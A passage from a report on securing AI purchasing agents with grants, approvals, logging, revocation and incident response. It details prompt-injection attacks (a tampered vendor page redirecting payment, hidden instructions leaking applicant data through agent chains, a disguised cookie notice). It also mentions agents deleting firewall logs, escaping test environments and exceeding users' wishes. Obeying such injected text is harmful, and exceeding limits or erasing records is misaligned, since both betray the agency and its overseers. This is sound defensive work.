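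*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, explains that information an agent finds during its work can inform a decision without granting any authority. The vendor's page is a reasonable source for the price of DIAGRAM-25, but nobody has given its author the right to redirect the agency's payments.

The checks would not stop two variants of the attack. The tampered page could raise the price from $3,800 to $3,950, which is still within Dana's limit. Agent 07 could also tell Dana that the vendor has changed banks, and she could ask a colleague to update the record. Every software check would then pass, because an authorized employee made the change. A long-standing protection against this is for the colleague to phone the vendor, on a number the agency already had, before changing the record.

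### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

To check the source of the account number, the gateway needs a record of where each value came from. An ordinary agent can't provide one reliably, because its model processes Dana's request and the vendor's page as one body of text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the request and the page separate by using two models.

The first, called the privileged model, sees Dana's request but never sees the vendor's page. It writes a short program for the whole task before any tool runs. A simplified version for one renewal might be:

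```
page  = read_page("V-1042")
price = ask_quarantined_model("12-month price of DIAGRAM-25", page)
create_order("V-1042", "DIAGRAM-25", 12, price)
```

The second, called the quarantined model, reads the page but has no tools. It returns a value, which ordinary software puts into the program as `price`. A notice about a new bank account can at worst corrupt that value. It can't add a line to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notice.

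CaMeL also labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks those labels before each tool call. These checks can block a dangerous value even when the call itself is legitimate. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the program is right to send a message, but injected text has changed the recipient's address. The paper describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but later measurements are less favorable.

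*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialists. On AssetOpsBench, a collection of professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write its program without seeing what the tools will return, which is hard when the next step depends on the last result. In a comparison in *ATrust* (2026), CaMeL cut the success rate of an older, weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on travel tasks from 55% to 5%, and attacks on those tasks succeeded 0.71% of the time with or without CaMeL.

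Peters-Gill and colleagues discovered a further weakness in Dana's arrangement, in which agent 12 reads quotes for agent 07. Their demonstration uses three agents, all running CaMeL. A user asks for a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetches the records from a database in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, a coordinating agent summarizes them, and a third agent sends the summary. The first two agents treat the records as untrusted data, but the coordinator puts the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so it follows the hidden instruction and also emails the applicants' details to a stranger.

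The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One part holds the instruction, and the software blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. If Dana's agency used this design, agent 12 could pass on a price but not an instruction.

On a set of simulated attacks, the average success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, because the attacks never succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.5. Strong models may still need CaMeL, since Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to their target have broken every frontier model tested that way. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest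 models.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, move part of the checking to an earlier stage. CaMeLoT converts the privileged model's program into a map of every path it could take, and a program called a model checker tests that map against the rules before any tool runs. One of the rules concerns payments:

$$\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})$$

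"Tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source, and the rule must hold on every path through the program. If a program breaks a rule, the model checker returns the offending path, and the privileged model uses it to write a better program. This happens before the program runs, so there are no actions to undo. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

This rule would stop a payment to the account ending in 7745, but it would also stop both of Dana's renewals, because their prices come from the vendors' pages. Her agency would have to require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted price, and rely on the $4,000 cap to limit the damage. Nikolaou and colleagues use checks during the run to enforce rules that depend on actual values, such as a cap.

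Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to protect in this way, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. Their system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance with five attempts at each task, and about 28% with one. The one-attempt figure is more relevant for an agent that spends money, because such an agent can't place five orders and keep the best one.

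The remaining attacks steer the agent into a branch that the program already contains. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The extra checks they tried, such as having a second model inspect the screen, didn't reliably prevent this.

These systems are all research prototypes. Dana's agency could adopt the basic idea without using them, since her errand needs only one uncertain value from each vendor, the price. It could restrict Agent 12 to returning a number, and the purchasing system could reject anything else.

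### Keys and accounts the agent acquires

An agent may finish a task with more access than it had at the start. When V-1042 renews the diagram tool, its website might return an administrator's key that lets the holder read every diagram in the agency. The checks on the purchase all pass, because Dana approved a renewal and the vendor delivered one, but they don't cover what agent 07 may do with the key.

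Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, a paper from September, treat the use of such a resource as a separate decision. For Dana's renewal, their procedure would have six steps:

1. Propose. The agent asks to buy the renewal, and the gateway checks the request.
2. Reserve. The purchasing system sets aside the money.
3. Dispatch. The order goes to the vendor.
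4. Quarantine. Whatever the vendor returns goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
5. Resolve. Software finds out from the vendor's authenticated records what the key can actually do.
6. Activate. The agent may use the key only if its powers, together with everything the agent already holds, are within the limits Dana's agency has set.

Even then, the agent receives only a reference to the key. The gateway checks each request before using the key on the agent's behalf.

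Spending limits can't replace this procedure. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a read-only cloud computer and receives one with administrator rights at the permitted price. They also describe an agent that is allowed one helper but signs up for four free ones under different names. An agent's login to a service can also stay active after a refund.

Their software accepted all 20 harmless sequences in a test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a more realistic test that started containers (isolated programs) on a real computer, it completed both harmless cases and let none of the 16 unsafe ones start anything unauthorized. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, so the results mainly confirm that the software follows its rules. The method also depends on accurate information from the provider. They examined records from five existing sources and found that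 no single record contained everything the activation step needs.

An agency can't buy a finished version of this yet. Until then, the purchasing office could have vendors send new keys and logins to Luis, who is responsible for the agent's software, and make sure the agent can't access them.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Sandboxes and network rules work regardless of the agent's goals or what it has read. The agency's gateway already restricts the addresses that agent 07 can contact, so a hidden instruction to upload the vendors' quotes to a stranger's server will fail.

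The UK incident shows why the network rule deserves as much thought as the sandbox. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other tests, and it now intends to require a justification whenever it grants internet access. Even a narrow rule wouldn't stop the agent from leaking one vendor's price to the other, because the agent has to contact both.

Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any tool that needs the network weakens the isolation. This is a serious burden for a programmer whose agent needs a new tool every hour, but a small one for Dana's agency, whose renewal agent does the same few things all year.

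### Which actions should wait for a person

Dana gave her grant before she left, but the agency still has to decide when the agent must ask for approval. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or extends the grant.

Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo or that exceed the authority granted to the agent. Examples include sending confidential information outside the agency and, unless the grant precisely covers them, paying an invoice or deleting records. Changes to information that later checks rely on also deserve a person's attention, even if they look minor, because anyone who can alter a vendor's bank account details or an agent's permissions can make a bad payment pass the fixed rules.

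By this test, neither of Dana's orders needs another approval. She has already chosen the vendor, the product and the maximum price, and asking her again would only teach her to approve requests without reading them. An order above $4,000 should go back to her. A change of bank account should go to whoever maintains the vendor records, because that person has a procedure for checking it and Dana doesn't.

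The agency also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Refusal is the safe default, but it leaves work unfinished. *Flowsh* (2026) tested a command-line tool that tracks where an agent's information came from and asks for approval when it might flow somewhere unsafe. When the researchers denied every request, the agent completed 58.8% of office-style knowledge tasks, down from 88.2%.

Better design can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. In the programming tasks that agents completed without approvals, Flowsh made 2.13 requests per task, compared with 33.40 for a cruder version of the same idea. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, which has the agent plan around the security rules. On a set of web tasks, such as commenting on a post, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks suited Prudentia because the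 agent could decide each step without reading anything a stranger had written. *SPIDES* (2026) reports a similar result for browser agents, with no successful attacks and fewer approvals than earlier defenses that gave the same guarantees. It relies on the website's operator to label the parts of each page, and the operator may have no reason to do so.

### What the approver needs to see

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so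 nothing on a normal approval screen would alert the user.

The researchers propose four rules for the screen:

- Quote the user's original instructions word for word.
- Show the exact action, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description, and check again if any detail changes after the approval.
- State the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones in a single sentence.
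- Link that statement to the evidence, and show where evidence is missing.

They tested the design on 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the screen, with 20 people per version.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
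| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer mistakes. Stating the combined effect had a less certain benefit. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues also found no advantage over the log when the problem depended on several linked steps.

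For the tampered vendor page, a screen that follows these rules might read:

```
You allowed:      one 12-month renewal of DIAGRAM-25 from V-1042,
                  at most $4,000
About to happen:  order for $3,800, payment to account ending 7745
Effect:           this pays an account the agency has never used.
                  The number came from the vendor's web page.
Account on file:  ending 0192
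```

A screen that read only "Renew DIAGRAM-25 for $3,800?" would describe the same order accurately, and Dana would have every reason to approve it.

### Approving outside the agent

If the agent displays the approval request and collects the answer, a manipulated agent can misdescribe the order or approve it itself. The request and the answer should therefore go through a separate channel, such as an app on Dana's phone that receives the order directly from the gateway. Her login there should be at least as strong as the one she used to create the grant.

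The approval also has to apply to one exact order. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of an operation. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credentials. It checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself, so the agent never has the means to carry out a different one. Dana's agency could get a similar result by having her phone sign a digest of the order:

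$$h = H(\text{order number},\ \text{vendor},\ \text{product},\ \text{price},\ \text{account})$$

Before paying, the purchasing system computes the digest again. If the agent has replaced 0192 with 7745 since Dana approved the order, the two digests differ and the payment fails. The order number prevents the agent from using one approval twice.

A person can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce approval requests, but notes that standards for involving people in agents' decisions may not exist yet. CaMeL's programs suit this well because they list the steps in advance, and the three-line program for Dana's first renewal is short enough for anyone to check. The plans that Foerster and colleagues needed for screen-driven agents averaged 213 lines of code with about 40 branches. Few people would read one carefully, and an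 office worker might not understand it.

An approved plan protects Dana only if other software enforces it. Otherwise the agent can show her a sensible plan, later read a hidden instruction and do something else. Grant 318 already works much like an enforced plan. It fixes the outcomes she will accept but leaves the order of the steps open.

### How often people say yes

The best measurements of approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask before running most commands. An earlier count found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% in August. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were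 presumably about the plan's quality rather than safety, but they still suggest that people read plans.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one approval prompt partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest evidence so far of consent fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them.

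Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a special environment with none of their own files at risk, and might have been more careful otherwise. But the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the simplest screen. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and each person decided on only 12. People probably look harder when they expect trouble, and they come to expect less of it from an agent that behaves well most of the time.

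Users also find ways to avoid the questions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched the checks off or told the program not to ask again about commands. NIST compares overly chatty agents to attackers who bombard people with login prompts. Those attackers also rely on people growing tired of being asked.

The automated check, a language model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so if both had reviewed every command and either could block it, together they would have stopped 943.

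A model that checks another model's actions uses judgment rather than a fixed rule, and it makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. According to Anthropic, in the cases it missed, the check usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

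### More approvals or firmer limits?

The reason to ask people often is that they can notice something no rule anticipated. In the UK incident, a human maintainer stopped the malicious code after the agent had found a way around the technical obstacles. But that maintainer was reviewing a contribution to a project they maintained, which is very different from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon. AISI warns that several of the failed attempts nearly succeeded, and that vigilance stopped them where a technical barrier should have.

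Careful approval also takes time. Suppose an agency's staff create 50,000 grants a year and each errand produces 20 requests. At 33.2 seconds a request, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best screen, the staff would spend

$$50{,}000 \times 20 \times 33.2\ \text{seconds} \approx 9{,}200\ \text{hours a year}$$

That is full-time work for about five people, and if they tire as Anthropic's testers did, they will miss most of the dangerous requests. Carefully approving each grant once would take about 460 hours.

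A fixed limit works as well on the thousandth order as on the first, and it takes almost no effort to apply. But somebody has to think of it beforehand. Grant 318 didn't limit which account could be paid, because Dana naturally assumed that the agency would pay the vendor. Limits can also be too tight, and every legitimate order they block becomes another request for approval.

The evidence favors fixed limits for anything the agency can state in advance, with an automated check as a second layer if the agent has broad tools such as a command line. People should handle the exceptions. If exceptions arrive every day, the agency should find the cause and change the grant or the rule.

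Suppose V-1042 quotes $4,150 for the diagram tool. The gateway blocks the order and sends Dana the old price, the new price and her limit. This is the only question she receives in 48 hours, so she will probably read it.

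## Recording actions, withdrawing authority and handling incidents

The gateway that allows or blocks each order is also the best place to record it, because Agent 07 can't go around the gateway. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records. Otherwise it could delete them, as the patching agent deleted the firewall logs.

### What a record has to contain

SP 800-53 already requires Dana's agency to log certain facts about important events. Under AU-3, a record must establish what happened, when and where, what the source was, how it turned out and who or what was involved. If Dana places an order herself, her name is enough to answer the last question. If an agent places it, an investigator needs more:

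- the principal whose authority the agent used
- the agent, with the version of its software and model
- the grant, including its version in case Dana has changed a limit
- the chain of agents between Dana and the order
- the inputs, meaning the task and any outside text that influenced the order
- the policy decision, with the rules and facts behind it
- the result

For the first renewal, with invented values, the record might be:

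```
{
  "record": 90212,
  "time": "2026-12-02T14:12:04-05:00",
  "operation": "318-V1042",
  "principal": "dana",
  "agent": {
    "id": "renewal-agent-07", "build": "4.2",
    "model": "M-9 (reported by vendor)"
  },
  "grant": { "id": "318", "version": 1 },
  "chain": ["dana", "renewal-agent-07"],
  "inputs": [
    { "what": "task text", "digest": "9f3c..." },
    { "what": "V-1042 quote, read by agent 12", "digest": "51ab..." }
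  ],
  "request": {
    "action": "create_order", "vendor": "V-1042",
    "product": "DIAGRAM-25", "months": 12, "price": "3800.00"
  },
  "decision": {
    "result": "allow", "rules": "2026-11-18",
    "spent_before": "0.00", "human_approval": "not required"
  },
  "result": {
    "order": "4471", "status": "payment sent",
    "pay_to": "acct-0192", "account_from": "vendor file"
  },
  "previous": "c07e..."
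}
```

This is the second of two records for the same operation. The gateway writes the first, with the result "unknown", before it forwards the order. If the connection then fails, the agency at least knows that an order may exist.

Suppose an auditor later finds that V-1042's list price was $3,400. The auditor can use the record to find the saved quote. If the quote shows $3,800, the vendor overcharged or someone tampered with its page. If it shows $3,400, agent 12 misread it, and the auditor can check whether other misreadings began with the same version of the model. The agency could also save the agent's explanation of what it did, but only as a clue, because a manipulated agent may write a misleading one.

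### Evidence that holds up in a dispute

Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that someone can't plausibly deny taking an action. It is the purpose of AU-10, which Dana's agency added to its baseline.

Digital signatures provide much of this evidence. Dana's card can sign the grant, the agent's key signs the order, and the gateway signs its decision. If the three private keys are kept in different places, a thief who steals one can't forge the whole sequence. A message authenticated with a secret that two systems share is weaker evidence, because either system could have produced it.

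A signature shows which key was used, but who used it and why must be inferred. Dana could still argue that malware used her card or that a caller deceived her. The agent's signature doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following.

The log also needs protection against people who can reach the storage. A common method links each record $r_i$ to all the earlier ones through a digest:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ r_i)$$

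The field `previous` in the example holds $h_{i-1}$. If someone changes record 90,000, its digest changes, and so does every digest after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the agency should send the latest digest every hour to a system that this administrator can't reach. The administrator could then rewrite at most the last hour of records unnoticed. The method doesn't stop a compromised gateway from writing a false record.

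### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Saved inputs can reveal a hidden instruction, but they also contain everything else the agent read. For Dana's errand, they include two vendors' confidential prices. For an agent that sorts email, they would include copies of employees' medical notes and complaints about their managers, which might be open to staff who could never have opened the mailboxes.

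Storage costs hardly limit how much the agency can record. If each errand produced 2 megabytes of text, 50,000 errands a year would fill only 100 gigabytes, so keeping less is a choice the agency has to make. Microsoft warns in its advice on AI incidents that privacy-protecting defaults reduce the evidence available afterward. An agency that saves no prompts may never learn why its agent placed a strange order.

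A reasonable compromise is to keep the log for years and the text of the inputs for a shorter time. The log holds only digests of the inputs, each computed with a random number to prevent guessing, as in SD-JWT. The text goes into a separate store, encrypted with a different key for each errand. After perhaps 90 days without a dispute, the agency deletes the key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain of digests intact. If a vendor later produces its own copy of a quote, the agency can still check whether the agent read that version, provided it kept the random number.

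### Reasons to withdraw authority

Grant 318 expires automatically on December 3, but the agency may have to end it earlier. How much authority the agency should withdraw depends on the reason.

| What happened | What to withdraw | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished both renewals | Grant 318 and its tokens | The agent's registration, for the next errand |
| Dana moved to another job | All of Dana's grants. A colleague who wants the work done creates a new one. | Other people's grants to the same agent |
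| Someone stole Dana's login | Her sessions and every grant made since the theft, however normal it looks. Staff pause her older grants until they have checked them. | Other people's grants, if the thief couldn't reach them |
| The agent behaves oddly | The agent's access, whoever it is working for | Dana's own login |

SP 800-53 requires an agency to disable people's accounts when they leave and review their access when they change jobs, by deadlines the agency sets. None of the baselines include AC-3(8), an enhancement that covers how quickly a withdrawn permission stops working. An agency can therefore close Dana's account on time while an agent continues to place orders in her name.

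### Why a canceled token can still work

Many access tokens are self-contained. The login service signs the token, and the purchasing system checks the signature with a public key it already has and confirms that the token hasn't expired. The check is fast and works even when the login service is down, because the purchasing system doesn't need to contact it. But canceling a token doesn't change the agent's copy, so the purchasing system will accept that copy until it expires.

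RFC 7009 (2013) is an OAuth standard for canceling tokens. The agent's software notifies the login service that it no longer needs a token, and the service cancels the token. This works when a task is finished, but it is little use against a manipulated agent, which can keep its token by not sending the notice. The cancellation also takes place at the login service, so a purchasing system that doesn't check with that service won't detect it.

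With introspection, another OAuth standard, the purchasing system sends the token to the login service, which replies whether the token is still active. This adds a network call to every request. If the purchasing system saves the replies for five minutes to reduce the load, a canceled token can work for up to five more minutes.

With shared security signals, the login service notifies other systems of changes without waiting for them to check. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines signed messages for events such as a disabled account or a revoked session. The purchasing system can then reject every token that names Dana as its subject, whichever agent presents it. Messages can get lost, so tokens still need short lifetimes as a fallback.

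### A timeline for a sub-agent

Suppose Dana had allowed delegation, and agent 07 had appointed agent 16 to order the survey tool. The tokens last 10 minutes, and the login service copies changes from the personnel directory every 15 minutes. Staff disable Dana's account at 4 p.m. on December 2.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | Staff disable Dana's account in the directory, just after the login service has copied it. |
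| 4:14 | Agent 16 requests a new token. The login service still lists Dana as active and issues one. |
| 4:15 | The login service copies the directory again and stops issuing tokens under grant 318. |
| 4:24 | Agent 16's last token expires. |
| 4:25 | The purchasing system, which allows a minute for differences between clocks, starts rejecting the token. |

Let $d$ be the delay before the login service learns of the change, $L$ the token's lifetime and $s$ the allowance for clocks. If agent 16 gets its last token just before 4:15, it can act for

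$$w = d + L + s = 15 + 10 + 1 = 26\ \text{minutes}$$

Different arrangements give very different results:

| Arrangement | Longest time agent 16 can act |
|---|---|
| Eight-hour tokens, directory copied every 15 minutes | 8 hours 16 minutes |
| Ten-minute tokens, directory copied every 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The same, with introspection on every request | 15 minutes |
| Ten-minute tokens, and the directory alerts the login service at once | 11 minutes |
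| The directory alerts the login service and the purchasing system at once | Seconds |

Introspection can't remove the first 15 minutes, because the login service gives a wrong answer until its records show that Dana's account is closed. The table's figures also depend on the login service checking Dana's account whenever it issues a token. If it checks only the agent's certificate and the grant's deadline, agent 16 can continue until 3 p.m. the next day, 23 hours after the agency closed her account.

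Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a paper on withdrawing authority from groups of agents, suggest budgeting for this delay in actions instead of minutes. With $v$ requests per second, the budget is $v(L + d)$. One request per second gives

$$1 \times (600 + 900) = 1{,}500\ \text{requests}$$

That number is a limited concern for Dana's errand because the agent has already spent $3,800, leaving at most $3,200, and the grant allows only one more order. An agent with permission to read personnel files could copy 1,500 of them in the same time. The agency should pay for introspection or direct alerts for agents with that kind of access first.

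### Stopping the agent

Because all of agent 07's traffic passes through one gateway, Dana's agency has a faster method for its own systems:

1. Block grant 318 at the gateway. The next request under it fails, even with a valid token.
2. Cancel the grant at the login service, so that no agent can get a new token under it.
3. If the agent itself is suspect, remove its entry from the SPIRE server. Its current certificate may last up to an hour, so the login service and gateway should refuse it by name in the meantime.
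4. Cut off any sub-agents that have lost their authority.
5. Save the logs, the quotes and the agent's memory before anyone restarts or deletes it.
6. List every order with an unknown result.

Anyone in the purchasing office should be able to take the first step, because a mistaken block only delays a renewal. Someone who knows why a suspect agent stopped should decide whether to restart it.

### Withdrawing one branch

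Step 4 is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose agent 30 looks up how many licenses the agency's staff use. It works for agent 07 on Dana's behalf and for agent 08 on a colleague's behalf, and it passes part of the job to agent 31. If the agency withdraws agent 07's delegation to agent 30, cutting off agent 30 and everything below it would also stop the colleague's task.

Liu and colleagues treat the delegations as arrows in a graph $G$. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken route of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Dana or her colleague. Let $\text{reach}(G)$ be all the agents with such a route. Withdrawing the arrow $e$ should then stop exactly

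$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents whose routes all used $e$. Agents 30 and 31 still have a route through agent 08, so the set is empty and both continue to work for the colleague.

The opposite mistake is to leave agents running when they should stop. If agent 30 worked only for Dana and agent 31 belonged to a contractor, both should lose their authority. A system that searches only the agency's own register would stop agent 30 but miss agent 31.

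When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the system has to calculate their combined effect. Suppose thieves have stolen both Dana's and her colleague's logins. Withdrawing either delegation to agent 30 leaves the other in place, so a system that calculates the two results separately and adds them together stops no agents. It has to remove both delegations from the graph first and then look for remaining routes. In randomly generated graphs, adding separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

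Liu and colleagues also ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, a toolkit for building groups of agents. In all 320 test withdrawals where an agent had another valid delegation, VERA kept the agent working, while cutting the whole branch stopped it. A search confined to one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organization. The researchers controlled the workloads and the repeats had the same structure, so the tests confirm that both mistakes happen but don't measure how common they are.

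An outside company can check a withdrawal without calling a central server. Each agent's organization signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so whoever announces a withdrawal can't hide a delegation that is still in force. Checking the signatures for 2,000 agents took a median of 0.46 seconds. The company checks them once, when the withdrawal arrives, rather than for every order.

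VERA doesn't deliver the withdrawal, so the delays in the timeline remain. It also counts any surviving delegation route as enough for an agent to keep its authority. Agent 30's remaining route carries the colleague's limits, not Dana's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular route needs a different calculation. The gateway must therefore still reject anything agent 30 sends under grant 318. If agent 30 is behaving strangely, a second valid delegation doesn't justify keeping it running.

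### Actions already under way

Suppose agent 16 orders the survey tool for $3,100 at 4:20, and the purchasing system sends the order to the vendor but gets no reply. Blocking the grant prevents another attempt, but it doesn't cancel the first order or show whether the vendor received it.

Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of such a request and its authorization, and treating its cost as possibly spent until the service confirms what happened. Dana's agency should ask the vendor whether the request went through before anyone tries again. If a colleague creates a new grant for the same renewal before then, the agency may buy the renewal twice.

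Asking the vendor works best with an identifier that stays the same across attempts. Agents make this difficult because after a timeout they may reword the order, split it in two or try another tool. The purchasing system should therefore assign the identifier itself, as in `318-V1042` above, which combines the grant and the vendor.

If the order went through, the agency can ask for a cancellation or hold the payment, depending on the contract. Information is harder to get back. If agent 16 has told one vendor what the other charges, changing its permissions won't undo that. Withdrawing the agents' access also doesn't delete the copies they saved, so staff have to find and delete those separately.

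### When it becomes an incident

NIST's general guide to handling incidents is SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). Nelson (2026) writes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that earlier editions helped organizations set up a response team, while the 2025 revision treats incident response as part of managing security all year. SP 800-61r3 is guidance, but SP 800-53 requires Dana's agency to have a response plan and report incidents.

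Japan's AI Safety Institute considers frameworks like SP 800-61 inadequate for AI, because staff can't observe why a system made a decision and may be unable to control what it does next. It warns that an organization that can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than necessary. Good records and a way to withdraw a single delegation reduce that risk, even if the model's reasoning remains unclear.

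NIST, NSA and CISA issued their ten voluntary joint practices in October 2026, after models from several companies got out of test environments and broke into real systems that summer. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that they "may also apply to deployers".

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so a successful prompt injection isn't a control incident. If a tampered page leads agent 07 to pay the account ending in 7745, the agency has a cybersecurity incident. It has a control incident if the agent decides by itself that a three-year plan is better value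 and gets around the limits to buy it. The definition specifically covers unauthorized financial transactions.

Staff usually won't know at first which of the two they are facing. They need the saved inputs to find out, but they should stop the agent before they finish reading those inputs.

A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If an agent tries three ways to make a purchase that the gateway has refused, that would probably count as a near-miss, even though no money moved.

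### What an ordinary deployer can use

The right-hand column is one interpretation for Dana's agency.

| Stage | The ten practices | What Dana's agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organizational and personnel response readiness. | Restrict network access to a list of approved addresses, write down what should trigger a shutdown, and rehearse it. |
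| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure monitors. | Send an alert after repeated refusals, and test it with a forbidden order. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Save the inputs and block the grant at the gateway. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming activity. | Find the gap and close it before issuing a new grant. |
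| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell the vendors, report to CISA, and share lessons with other agencies. |

Most of the first practice applies to Dana's agency, including least privilege, clear instructions about the limits of a task, and security designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. It also includes single-use infrastructure, which would suit a 48-hour errand. Guarding against an agent that copies its own model's weights matters to Dana's model vendor but not to her agency, which doesn't have the weights.

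*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists outside auditors and executive decisions about restarting among the recommendations. Both would be excessive for two software renewals, and the official who authorized the purchasing system can decide about restarting. The warning in Johnson's account against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems applies to everyone. The president of METR, which evaluates advanced models, told Congress that leading companies had come to depend almost entirely on such monitoring because people can't read that much data. Dana's agent produces a handful of orders, so a person can read all of them.

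Her agency is already required to follow part of Practice 9. FISMA requires federal agencies to report security incidents, which it defines to include violations of security policy. That definition would probably cover an agent that breaks its limits. Private companies face a patchwork of duties. Poireault (2026) reported that the planned federal reporting rules for critical infrastructure still lacked key details in late September.

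Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises deployers who are just starting to list every key, service account and delegation token that the AI system uses, and to work out before an incident what staff can isolate without stopping essential work. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh (2026) says he believes few organizations have updated their response plans for AI.

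NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with over 400 participants and published its findings in November as IR 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Dana's agency needs those responsibilities clarified because, if a new model version causes a bad order, the agency has the gateway's log but only the vendor knows what changed in the model. Until NIST clarifies them, the contract should specify who investigates and which records the vendor must hand over.

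### People outside the organization

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes the October practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". But the document's definition covers incidents that affect external parties, the document recommends a channel for those parties to report problems, and practice 8 is about coordinating with them.

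The criticism still applies because the practices address the organization running the agent. They are voluntary, so they give a victim no right to a warning or to the logs. The victim can treat the event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and follow SP 800-61r3, but someone else holds much of the evidence. In the UK test incident, AISI had records of what its agents did, while the software maintainer had a code submission and messages from fictitious people.

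Dana's agency can address this without waiting for new rules by including in each order the operation's identifier, a statement that an agent placed the order, and a phone number for someone able to block the grant. A vendor that receives 40 orders in a minute could then have the agent stopped before the agency notices.

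## Testing whether the limits hold

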